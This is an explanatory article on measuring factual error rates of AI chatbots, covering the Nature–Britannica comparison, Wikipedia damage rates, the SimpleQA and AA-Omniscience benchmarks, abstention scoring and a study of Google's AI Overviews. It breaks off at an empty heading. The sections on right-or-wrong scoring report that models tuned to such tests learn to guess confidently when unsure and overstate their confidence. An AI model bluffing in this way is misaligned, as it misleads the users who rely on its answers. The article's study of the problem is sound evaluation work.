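# Measuring error rates in AI systems that generate a new answer to each query

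## From counting errors in an encyclopedia to measuring generated answers

The factual error rate of an AI system measures how often it presents something false as true. Developers often call such an error a hallucination. These errors occur in chatbots and in the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results. Both run on language models, programs that write an answer piece by piece, picking each piece partly at random from the likely continuations.

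An encyclopedia holds a fixed set of statements, so in principle someone could check them all and count the false ones. A chatbot writes a new answer for every query, and whether that answer contains an error depends on the question, its wording, the person asking, the system's settings and chance. Anyone measuring its error rate must first decide which answers to check. Even with a reference work, a well-known attempt to count errors ended in a public dispute over what the count meant.

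### Forty-two pairs of articles

In December 2005 the journal Nature compared the science coverage of Encyclopædia Britannica with that of Wikipedia, which volunteers had been writing since 2001. Its news staff chose the topics in advance, took the entries from the two websites and sent 50 pairs to experts in the subject, who did not know which encyclopedia each entry came from. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and 42 of them returned usable reviews. From these the staff counted 162 inaccuracies in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight of the 285 were serious, such as the misinterpretation of an important concept, and each encyclopedia had four. The worst entry was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, where a historian of science found 19 faults in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. Jim Giles, who wrote up the results,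 judged the difference in accuracy "not particularly great".

How large the difference looks depends on what one counts. *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* (2005), published in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reports that Britannica won 22 of the paired comparisons and Wikipedia won 10, with ten draws. But reviewers found no errors in four Wikipedia entries and only two Britannica entries, so 38 of the 42 Wikipedia entries contained an error, against 40 of 42 for Britannica. Counting articles with errors instead of total errors would have put Wikipedia ahead. A difference of two articles in 42 is noise, but the reversal shows that "errors per article" and "articles with an error" can rank two sources differently.

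Neither quantity is a rate per statement, because nobody counted the correct statements. People could therefore still argue about the effect of article length. The Signpost reported that an early reconstruction suggested the Wikipedia entries were longer and so had fewer errors for their size. The reconstruction turned out to have left out some of Britannica's material.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called Nature's research invalid and demanded a retraction. Much of the complaint concerned the texts that the reviewers saw. One reviewer received only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and faulted it for omissions. The "article" on the aldol reaction, a reaction in organic chemistry, consisted of passages from two entries that Nature's staff had joined together. Other texts came from yearbooks or from an encyclopedia for students. Britannica's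 editors also objected that Nature had accepted its reviewers' judgments without checking them. One reviewer had marked the spelling "Crotone" as a mistake for "Crotona", although the US Board on Geographic Names prefers "Crotone". Another had counted a missing chemical equation as an omission, although the editors had decided that a general reader could do without it. The editors also pointed out that, even on Nature's own figures, Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies than Britannica, which was hard to reconcile with a headline claim that Wikipedia "comes close".

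Nature (2006) refused to retract. Its editors had set out to compare what the two websites gave users, and Britannica's website included yearbook articles. In a longer reply, Nature conceded that the splicing of the aldol article may have confused its reviewer, but noted that two of the four faults there were plain errors of fact. It also admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' assertions, but argued that because the reviews were blind, honest mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias alike and averaged out. It added that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 points.

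The defence supports the comparison between the encyclopedias but not the error totals for each. If reviewers wrongly flagged one true statement in every entry from either source, the gap between the two would stay the same, but both averages would be too high by one. If Britannica disputed fewer than half of its 123 points, at least 62 were undisputed, or about 1.5 per article. Its average on the same reviews could therefore be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.9, depending on how many of the disputed points were real errors. An AI company that advertises an error rate is claiming how often its system is wrong, rather than how it compares with another, so it can't rely on the argument that mistakes in the checking cancel out.

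### Counting by statement and counting by reader

Wikipedia has something close to an error rate per statement. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 700 "atomic facts" drawn at random from a November 2024 copy of the English edition. An atomic fact is a short statement of one piece of information that a person can verify on its own. An AI tool searched the rest of the encyclopedia for anything that contradicted each fact. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence.

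The tool surely missed some contradictions, so the researchers treat 3.3% as a lower bound on the contradiction rate. That rate only roughly approximates the error rate. When two statements contradict each other, the sampled one may be true, and the method cannot detect a false statement that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts.

Semnani and colleagues also built a test set for AI systems from the same frozen copy. They started with articles on Wikipedia's list of vital topics and used an automatic filter to keep the facts most likely to be inconsistent. Of the 955 facts in the finished set, 34.7% were inconsistent, ten times the rate in the random sample. Almost all of the difference presumably comes from the filter. The set contains enough inconsistent facts to test a detector, but the 34.7% figure greatly overstates the share of Wikipedia that contradicts itself.

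A random sample of facts gives a sentence in an obscure article the same weight as one that millions of people read. Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007), in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*, instead estimated how often someone opened an article while it was damaged, meaning that vandalism or another edit had left it worse than useless. Because old traffic records no longer existed, they took each article's traffic in the spring of 2007 and scaled it back in time by the growth of Wikipedia as a whole, assuming that the relative popularity of articles had stayed fairly stable.

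About 5% of the 57.6 million revisions in the study were damaged, but only 188 million of an estimated 51 billion page views (0.37%) landed on a damaged page. Both rates are correct, though the first is about fourteen times the second. Editors usually repaired damage fast, and they fixed 42% of incidents within an estimated single view. Damage was much worse in some articles. In October 2006, more than 10% of the roughly 3.1 million views of the article "Wiki" showed damaged text, compared with 0.67% for Wikipedia as a whole. When someone deleted all the text in the article "Message", the page stayed empty for 35 hours and 120,000 views.

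These are not strictly error rates, because they count all kinds of damage and leave out honest mistakes that nobody reverted. Misinformation made up only 20% of the damage incidents that Priedhorsky and colleagues classified; the rest was mostly nonsense, obscenity, deletion and spam. Their automatic label for damage, which relied on the comments editors left when restoring an older version, was also imperfect. Judged against the majority opinion of three human judges, 77% of the revisions it labelled were really damaged, and it identified 62% of the damaged ones. Correcting for both faults, by multiplying by 0.77 and dividing by 0.62, would raise the share of damaged views from 0.37% to about 0.46%, if the label's mistakes fell evenly across page views. These limitations don't change the main result, which is that the same stored text has one rate when measured across its contents and another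 when measured across its readers, and the second depends on what people choose to read.

### A probability for each query

Nature could mail a reviewer an existing encyclopedia article, but a chatbot generates its answer only when someone asks. There is also no list of all the statements the chatbot might make from which to draw 700 at random. The chatbot has a tendency to err that differs from query to query, rather than a fixed set of errors to count.

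A query, q, must include everything that shapes the answer: the wording, the earlier conversation, the settings, any web pages the system looks up and whatever it knows about the user. The probability that the system's answer to q contains a factual error is p(q). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for any kind of behavior, as the probability that an output sampled for a given query shows that behavior, and calls it the elicitation probability. To estimate p(q), a tester asks the same query many times and calculates the share of answers that contain an error. Asking once shows only whether that one answer has an error, and if p(q) = 0.05, it will have none 19 times out of 20 on average.

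To get from single queries to a system, one needs to know how often each query comes up. This is the query distribution D: the relative frequency with which different queries, with their context and users, reach the system. If D(q) is the share of query q, the error rate is

R(D) = Σ D(q) × p(q), summed over all queries.

R(D) is the probability that an answer to a query drawn at random according to D contains an error. Because the error rate is defined only for a given D, the claim "This chatbot is wrong 3% of the time" is incomplete until someone specifies D, just as a road's average steepness is incomplete without the stretch of road it covers.

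Stored text is a simple case of the same formula. A frozen page shows everyone the same words, so p(q) is either 0 or 1, and only D has to be chosen. The 5% and 0.37% figures for damage on Wikipedia are both values of R(D), but the first weights every revision equally and the second weights in proportion to page views. For generated text, both p(q) and D are uncertain, and the main ways to measure error differ in their choice of D.

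A benchmark rate is the share of wrong answers on a fixed list of test questions. Its D gives every question on the list the same weight and every other question a weight of zero. Testers often want the rate to apply beyond the list. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a statistical model that makes this aim explicit. NIST's summary, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as accuracy on the questions on the list and "generalized accuracy" as accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the choice of questions adds another source of chance variation, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized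 accuracy. Neither measure involves the users of a product, and results from a list of hard trivia questions generalize, at best, to other hard trivia questions.

A user-weighted rate averages p(q) over queries in proportion to how often real users send them, so D comes from actual traffic or a careful imitation of it. The rate applies to a particular product and period, and the same model can have quite different rates in a homework app and a tool for lawyers.

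The worst-case rate is the highest p(q) over all queries in a stated set, rather than an average. Another version is the chance that a searcher finds an error within a stated number of attempts. The set has to be stated because the maximum over every possible query is presumably close to 1 for any current system, which would make the figure uninformative.

A third version ties the worst case to the amount of use. Jones and colleagues define the worst-query risk as the largest p(q) among n queries drawn from D. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that this maximum exceeds a threshold τ as 1 − F(τ)ⁿ for independent queries, where F(τ) is the share of queries whose risk is at or below τ. Suppose one query in a thousand has a better-than-even chance of producing an error. The chance of drawing at least one such query is about 10% in 100 queries,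 63% in 1,000, and nearly 100% in 10,000. R(D) does not change with the number of queries.

### One system, four rates

Suppose a chatbot errs on 1% of questions about common facts, 20% of questions about obscure facts, and 60% of questions with a false premise, such as "In what year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" (he won only one). The same chatbot's measured error rate could then be anywhere from 1% to 60%, depending on the mix of questions.

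| Query distribution | Common facts | Obscure facts | False premise | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 90% | 9% | 1% | 3.3% |
| More demanding users | 50% | 30% | 20% | 18.5% |
| Test with equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 27% |
| Worst type only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 60% |

For the general public the sum is 0.90 × 1% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 60%, or 0.9 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 3.3%. (This matches the share of contradicted facts in Wikipedia only by coincidence.) All four figures describe the same chatbot accurately, but a seller would be tempted to print the first and a critic the last.

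Small shifts in D can also noticeably change the overall error rate. False-premise questions make up 1% of the public's queries but cause 18% of the errors. If their share rose to 2% and the share of common-fact questions fell by the same amount, the overall rate would rise from 3.3% to 3.9% without any change in the model.

Rankings can also reverse. Suppose a second chatbot errs on 3% of common facts, 10% of obscure facts and 30% of false premises. Its error rate on the equal-weight test is 14.3%, compared with 27% for the first chatbot, so it looks about twice as reliable. But its error rate for the general public is 2.7 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the first, so a company that chose it based on the test would give its users more errors.

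The 60% is itself an average over the false-premise questions the tester happened to include, so the highest p(q) within the type is at least 60%. It could well be near 100%, because some of those questions may fool the chatbot every time and others hardly ever.

### What counts as one error, and who decides

The formula treats an answer as either wrong or not wrong, but a long answer can contain thirty statements, two of them false. Two common ways to score such answers are a claim-level rate and a response-level rate. The claim-level rate is the share of all factual statements that are false. The response-level rate is the share of answers that contain at least one error, which is what R(D) measures when p(q) is the chance that an answer contains an error.

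The gap between the claim-level and response-level error rates widens as answers get longer. If each statement had a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, an answer with ten statements would contain an error with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Real errors tend to cluster, since one wrong assumption can make several sentences false, and clustering lowers the response-level rate for the same number of false statements. If ten answers of ten statements each contain two false statements in total, the claim-level rate is 2%, but the response-level rate is 10% when both are in the same answer and 20% when they are in different answers. Clustering is how Wikipedia could have more errors than Britannica in Nature's sample and also more articles without any.

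Whether the claim-level or response-level rate is better depends on how people use the answers. Someone who copies a whole summary into a patient's file needs all of it to be true, while someone who looks up one date needs only that date to be right. A system can also lower its claim-level rate by padding its answers with safe, obvious statements, and its response-level rate by writing less. Abstentions, in which the system says it does not know or declines to answer, raise a similar problem because the rate depends on whether they are counted in the denominator.

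The grader is the person or model that decides whether a statement is false. In 2005 the graders were Nature's reviewers and the news staff who turned their comments into numbers. Graders can miss real errors or mark correct answers as false. When the error rate is low, these false alarms distort the measured rate more, because there are so many correct answers to mismark. If a grader catches every error made by the chatbot with a true rate of 3.3%, but also marks 2% of its correct answers as false, the measured rate is 3.3% + 0.02 × 96.7%, or 5.2%. More than a third of the reported errors are then correct answers. Collecting more answers does not help, since the grader gets the same share of them wrong.

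Human graders also disagree with one another, and falsehood seems to be among the harder things to agree on. Priedhorsky and colleagues had three judges sort 308 incidents of damage into types. At least two judges saw misinformation in 62 incidents, which gives the published figure of 20%. All three saw it in only 28 of those, and a single judge saw it in another 64 incidents. Requiring a unanimous vote would have lowered the figure to 9%, and requiring only one vote would have raised it to 41%. The judges agreed far more often about spam, because recognizing an advertisement takes no knowledge of the subject.

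### How many answers to check

Nobody can check every answer that a popular chatbot gives, so testers check a sample and estimate the rest. The basic arithmetic is that of an opinion poll. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks testers to think of their questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions, and to report how far the result might move with a different draw. For a share s measured on n independent questions, the standard error is

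SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ),

and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured share to 1.96 above it. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 answers from the first chatbot and finds 33 with an error. The standard error is 0.56 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 2.2% to 4.4%. Precision is expensive, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of n. To pin the rate down to within a tenth of a point either way, the tester would need about 123,000 answers.

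The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Some reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On one such test, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one the formula gave, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. The same problem can arise with a thousand queries from fifty users, or with forty rewordings of each of twenty-five questions.

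A measured error rate is uncertain because it depends on which questions the tester picked and on chance variation in each answer. Asking each question several times reduces only the second source of uncertainty, and reducing the first requires adding new questions. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each one twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds.

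The formula becomes unreliable with small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper whose title refers to the central limit theorem behind the 1.96, warns against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions. The failure is clearest when a tester finds no errors. If all twenty answers in a sample are correct, s and the standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width and wrongly implies that the system's error rate is certain to be 0.

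Surgeons faced this problem earlier, when they were reporting complication rates of zero for new keyhole operations. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that they use the rule of three: if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided that n is larger than 30. If each answer is wrong with probability p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. It is very nearly −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n.

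A hundred answers without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. To support the statement "fewer than one answer in 10,000 is false", a tester needs 30,000 consecutive error-free answers and a grader who can be trusted on all of them. Jones and colleagues note that tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a test of 3,000 answers finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which is a million wrong answers a day for a model that answers a billion queries daily.

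The limit also applies only to the D that supplied the queries. Three hundred correct answers about common facts show that the error rate on common facts is probably below 1%, but they give no information about the rate on false premises. Random sampling from real traffic only partly solves this, because rare types seldom appear. In the example, a sample of 100 queries from the general public has a 37% chance of containing no false premises, the type on which the chatbot fails most. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten, and if six of the ten answers were wrong, the true error rate for the type could be anything from roughly 30% to 90%. A tester who cares about false premises needs to collect at least several hundred of them deliberately, then weight the result by their 1% share when adding it to a user-weighted rate.

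## A fixed list of questions: SimpleQA

The easiest way to collect enough difficult questions is to have people write them. In late 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a list of 4,326 short questions, each with a single answer that a grader can check. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Testers normally give models the questions without web search, so the results show how many facts a model has stored and whether it makes up an answer when it doesn't know the fact. The models of 2024 are long out of date, but testers still use a cleaned-up version of the list and argue about how to score it.

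### How OpenAI picked the questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe how OpenAI built SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. Human annotators, whom OpenAI calls AI trainers, wrote the questions and cited a web page to support each answer. The answer had to be indisputable and could not change over time, so a question about a TV character's partner, for example, had to name the season. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

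The questions also had to be hard. Each trainer reviewed four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question unless at least one answer was wrong. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of the models with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let some easier questions through.

SimpleQA is therefore an adversarially selected set, meaning a set of test prompts that someone kept because they made some model fail. Such a filter can greatly change an error rate. The imaginary chatbot errs on 3.3% of the general public's queries. Suppose a tester asks it each query four times and keeps only the queries it gets wrong at least once. A query with error probability p is kept with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴, which is 4% for common facts, 59% for obscure facts and 97% for false premises. The chatbot's error rate on the kept queries is 17%, five times as high, solely because of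 the filter.

In that example the tester could undo the filter because the original mix of queries was known. SimpleQA has no original mix, because its trainers started from whatever questions they could think of. When OpenAI published the list, its GPT-4o model answered 61% of the questions wrongly, and reweighting can't convert that figure into the share of wrong answers its users saw. The 61% isn't a worst-case rate either, since a question qualified if at least one of four attempts failed, and nobody searched for the questions on which GPT-4o failed most.

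At best, SimpleQA represents short questions about stable facts that an annotator could look up and that some 2023 or 2024 model got wrong. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions, and a third of the answers are dates. The list has no requests for advice, no recent events and no long answers. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets short answers right also gets the facts right in a long one. Web search also affects the results, and testers have since put SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews, which do search. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking erred far more often on SimpleQA than in the company's sample of real ChatGPT conversations.

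*FACTS Parametric*, a test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), began with questions that reflected the interests of many users, but its designers then kept only the ones that models found challenging. Although the topics may still resemble what people ask about, the error rate no longer reflects how often models answer users' questions wrongly.

### Mistakes in the answer key

To check the answer key, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. An AI grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 and found that the grader had wrongly rejected 15, the trainer had made mistakes in 13, and the other 28 revealed problems with the questions or the answers in the key. For instance, reputable sources disagree about when Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the same exhibition in two different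 years. They estimated that about 3% of the list has such problems.

Together, the grader's 15 mistakes and the 28 faulty questions suggest that even a flawless model would have lost about 4% of its points. If a model is marked wrong on 6% of questions, these problems could account for most of its measured error.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found other faults in the list, including 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded, presumably because a trainer could write many similar questions quickly. A model that is bad at Colombian municipal history loses a point for each, so these questions are not independent. The Google researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, corrected or dropped disputed answers and cut the list to 1,000 questions. They also dropped 809 questions for a reason unrelated to accuracy, which was that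 the sources came from web publishers that restrict AI companies' use of their pages.

Some of these choices changed the scores. The original key gave 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers serving in 2019, and the grader rejected the answer 8,333. Accepting a range for such numbers raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4. The researchers then removed 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly, to leave room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. On average, models scored almost the same on the new list as on the old one, because the selection of hard questions offset the gains from cleaning.

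By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was reporting a score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues had already found nearly perfect performance on the list with search and other tools switched on, so a low score without tools is little evidence of how often a product that looks things up will be wrong.

### Three denominators

A model that lacks a fact can guess or abstain, and the choice affects its error rate as much as its knowledge does. In 2025 OpenAI published SimpleQA results for two of its smaller models. Out of every 100 questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 right and 26 wrong and abstained on 52. The older o4-mini got 24 right and 75 wrong and abstained on one. By accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points. Its errors can be expressed in three ways:

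| Errors as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 26/100 = 26% | 75/100 = 75% |
| Attempted questions | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

All three denominators are in use. Wei and colleagues report incorrect answers as a share of all questions. They also report "correct given attempted", and subtracting that from 100% gives incorrect answers as a share of attempted questions. The testing company Artificial Analysis divides incorrect answers by the number of questions not answered correctly, and calls the result the "hallucination rate" on its own test, AA-Omniscience.

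Dividing errors by the number of questions gives the chance that someone who asks a question from the list gets a false answer. Dividing errors by the number of attempted questions gives the chance that an answer the model gives is false, which is what a reader looking at an answer wants to know. The last measure describes how the model behaves when it fails to get the right answer, so a reader can't apply it to an answer on the screen.

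The choice of denominator can make two models look alike or very different. Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 99% of the questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 attempted only 36%. Both were wrong on about 45% of the questions they attempted. Over all questions, Gemini was wrong 44% of the time and Claude 16%, but Gemini also gave almost three times as many correct answers.

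### AA-Omniscience and a misleading headline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and Artificial Analysis tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The main score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions.

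When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a program that abstained on every question would have come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page shows Claude Fable 5.2 in the lead with 67. These scores understate the improvement, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

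A different model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4.2%. This means that, of the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 4.2%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, misinterprets the figure by writing that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Voss also reports that Carbon answered at least 45% of questions correctly, so the rate is calculated from at most 55% of the questions, and Carbon was wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

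The headline makes the model look worse than it is, and the same misreading would understate Fable's accuracy far more. Fable answers 79% of the questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%, even though it gets only about one question in eight wrong. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably knows few of the answers and nearly always abstains.

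### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to scoring. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, a model that is 10% sure of an answer can expect 0.1 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will therefore tend to produce models that guess when unsure, as students do in an exam without negative marking.

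SimpleQA's main score, the F-score, has a weaker form of the same fault. It is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. On this measure, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 30% and o4-mini scores 24%. But one more attempt raises the expected F-score whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so a model with an F-score of 30% can raise its expected score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 15%.

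The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. Abstentions still score 0. A model whose chance of being right is c can expect c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) points from answering, which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at 0.75 it is 3 (their paper misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9. Applied to 100 questions for the two OpenAI models, this gives:

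| Threshold t | Penalty per error | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −212 | −651 |

o4-mini loses its lead at a penalty of about 0.04 points per wrong answer, because it gave only two more right answers than the other model but 49 more wrong ones. At t = 0.5, neither model scores better than it would by abstaining on every question, since each is right on less than half of the questions it attempts. These totals are somewhat unfair to both models, which were not told about a penalty and might have abstained more if the prompt had stated a threshold of 0.9.

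### Objections to the penalty

The size of the penalty is arbitrary, and changing it can change which model ranks first. Fable leads AA-Omniscience with a penalty of 1, but with a penalty of 9 it would score 79 − 108 = −29, while Carbon would score at least 24. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which differs between users and applications. They argue that stating the threshold is at least fair to the model, because it can adjust its behavior accordingly, and that one model could score best at every threshold. This is a reasonable defense of the test, but a hospital or a quiz app would still have to decide which threshold to look at.

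A more practical objection is that abstention makes it harder to compare what models know. When the research group Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%, according to the group's *SimpleQA Verified* page. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that wrong answers carry no penalty. Abstentions fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The group now reports only the share of correct answers, which is close to what Kalai and colleagues warn against, though it does compare all the models on the same terms.

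Both kinds of test are useful, but their error rates aren't comparable. Epoch AI's instruction turns nearly every gap in a model's knowledge into a wrong answer, while AA-Omniscience encourages the model to leave such questions unanswered. Adding a single paragraph of instructions can therefore change a model's error rate on the same 1,000 questions. Neither instruction is likely to resemble what a typical user types.

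It is also unclear how much of the bluffing comes from the scoring. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy for a test-taker who wants points, but they don't show that the tests made the models guess. Claude 3 Sonnet abstained on 75% of SimpleQA's questions in 2024, when most popular tests gave no credit for abstaining, so at least one developer was able to resist the incentive. The model looked poor by accuracy as a result, with only 6% of the questions right. A convincing test of the theory would be to train two copies of a model, one under each scoring rule, and compare how often they bluff.

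Kalai and colleagues want the popular tests to change, because a few special hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others. Some evaluators have moved in this direction. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests in the company's main ranking. The company also adds an option to decline when it runs the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which was one of the nine tests that gave no credit for abstaining. Anthropic's key measure for its Claude Mythos Preview model was right answers minus wrong ones, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

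A penalty for wrong answers works best on a model that can estimate how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, the models consistently overstated it. Asking the same question 100 times gave a better signal. The more often a model repeated an answer, the more often that answer was correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. So in 2024, models' repeated answers already contained at least some of the information needed to decide when to abstain, even if their stated confidence did not reflect it well.

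### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues argue that some errors arise before anyone scores the model. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can't infer a stranger's birthday from the rest of that text, so it can reliably give only birthdays that appeared in the text.

A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates what share of later birthday statements will concern birthdays missing from a sample of text, using the facts that occur in the sample exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in a large sample concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, then roughly 20% of further statements will concern people whose birthdays the sample lacks. A model that imitates the text will state a date for those people too, and the date will nearly always be wrong. The model may well have memorized the birthdays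 that appear only once, but their number matters only as an indication of how many others are missing.

The theorem puts a lower bound on the error rate after pretraining. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the number of facts seen exactly once, divided by N, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by taking all the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m and comparing how often the model produces them with how often they occur in the training text. With s = 20%, a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18%. With ten thousand examples, the third term alone is 90%, so the bound is negative and therefore uninformative.

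The proof assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, that there is only one way to write it, and that the training text contains no errors. Real text does contain errors, and Kalai and colleagues reasonably expect these to raise the error rate. The proof also assumes that questions arrive with the same frequencies as in the training text. They expect higher error rates when the frequencies differ, but the effect depends on how they differ. If users ask mostly about Einstein's birthday, they will see fewer errors than the bound implies. The theorem sets D in R(D) to the frequencies in the training text, so it gives no lower bound on a product's user-weighted error rate.

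The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable, as Kalai and colleagues point out. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound doesn't rule this out because the program is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, replying "I don't know" far more often than the training text would suggest. Later training can also make a language model abstain more often, if developers reward it for abstaining when it can't answer correctly.

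## Google's AI Overviews: from a test score to millions of wrong answers an hour

The best-known attempt to measure errors in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini models write above the search results, used the questions from SimpleQA. At the request of The New York Times, the AI startup Oumi put the 4,326 questions to Google twice. The Overviews were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the system from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The Times published the results in April 2026, and the Miami Herald reprinted its article as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* According to the article, Google processes more than five trillion searches a year and therefore gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour.

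The 91% is a score on SimpleQA, a fixed list of questions. Using it to estimate that Google's users see "tens of millions" of wrong answers requires assuming that every search produces an Overview, which is false, and that people's ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA, which nobody outside Google can test.

### How Oumi graded the answers

Webb (2026) describes the procedure in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software typed each question into Google, retried several times if no Overview appeared, and took a screenshot of the text. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the Overview with SimpleQA's answer key, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the linked pages supported each claim. People reviewed only a small sample of these verdicts. For HallOumi++, Webb mentions 25 Overviews.

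Oumi could use an Overview only if it could retrieve every passage the Overview linked to. In February that left 1,609 questions, or 37% of the list. Chance variation in a sample of that size is about 1.4 percentage points either way, but the error rate on the other 2,717 questions is unknown.

GPT-5 also checked only the answer to the question, not any other facts in the Overview. If the question was when a museum opened, a summary with the right year and the wrong city would count as correct. The February Overviews made about three claims each, so the share with at least one false statement could well be higher than 9%.

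As the answers became more accurate, the linked pages supported them less often. The Times reported that the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked pages did not fully support them, rose from 37% in October to 56% in February. In Webb's breakdown, 37% and 56% are shares of all answers, right and wrong, to the 158 questions that Oumi could compare across both rounds. As shares of the correct answers, they would be 42% and 60%. The increase is large by either calculation. The share of wrong answers to those questions fell from 11% to 6%, which could easily be chance.

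### Google's objections

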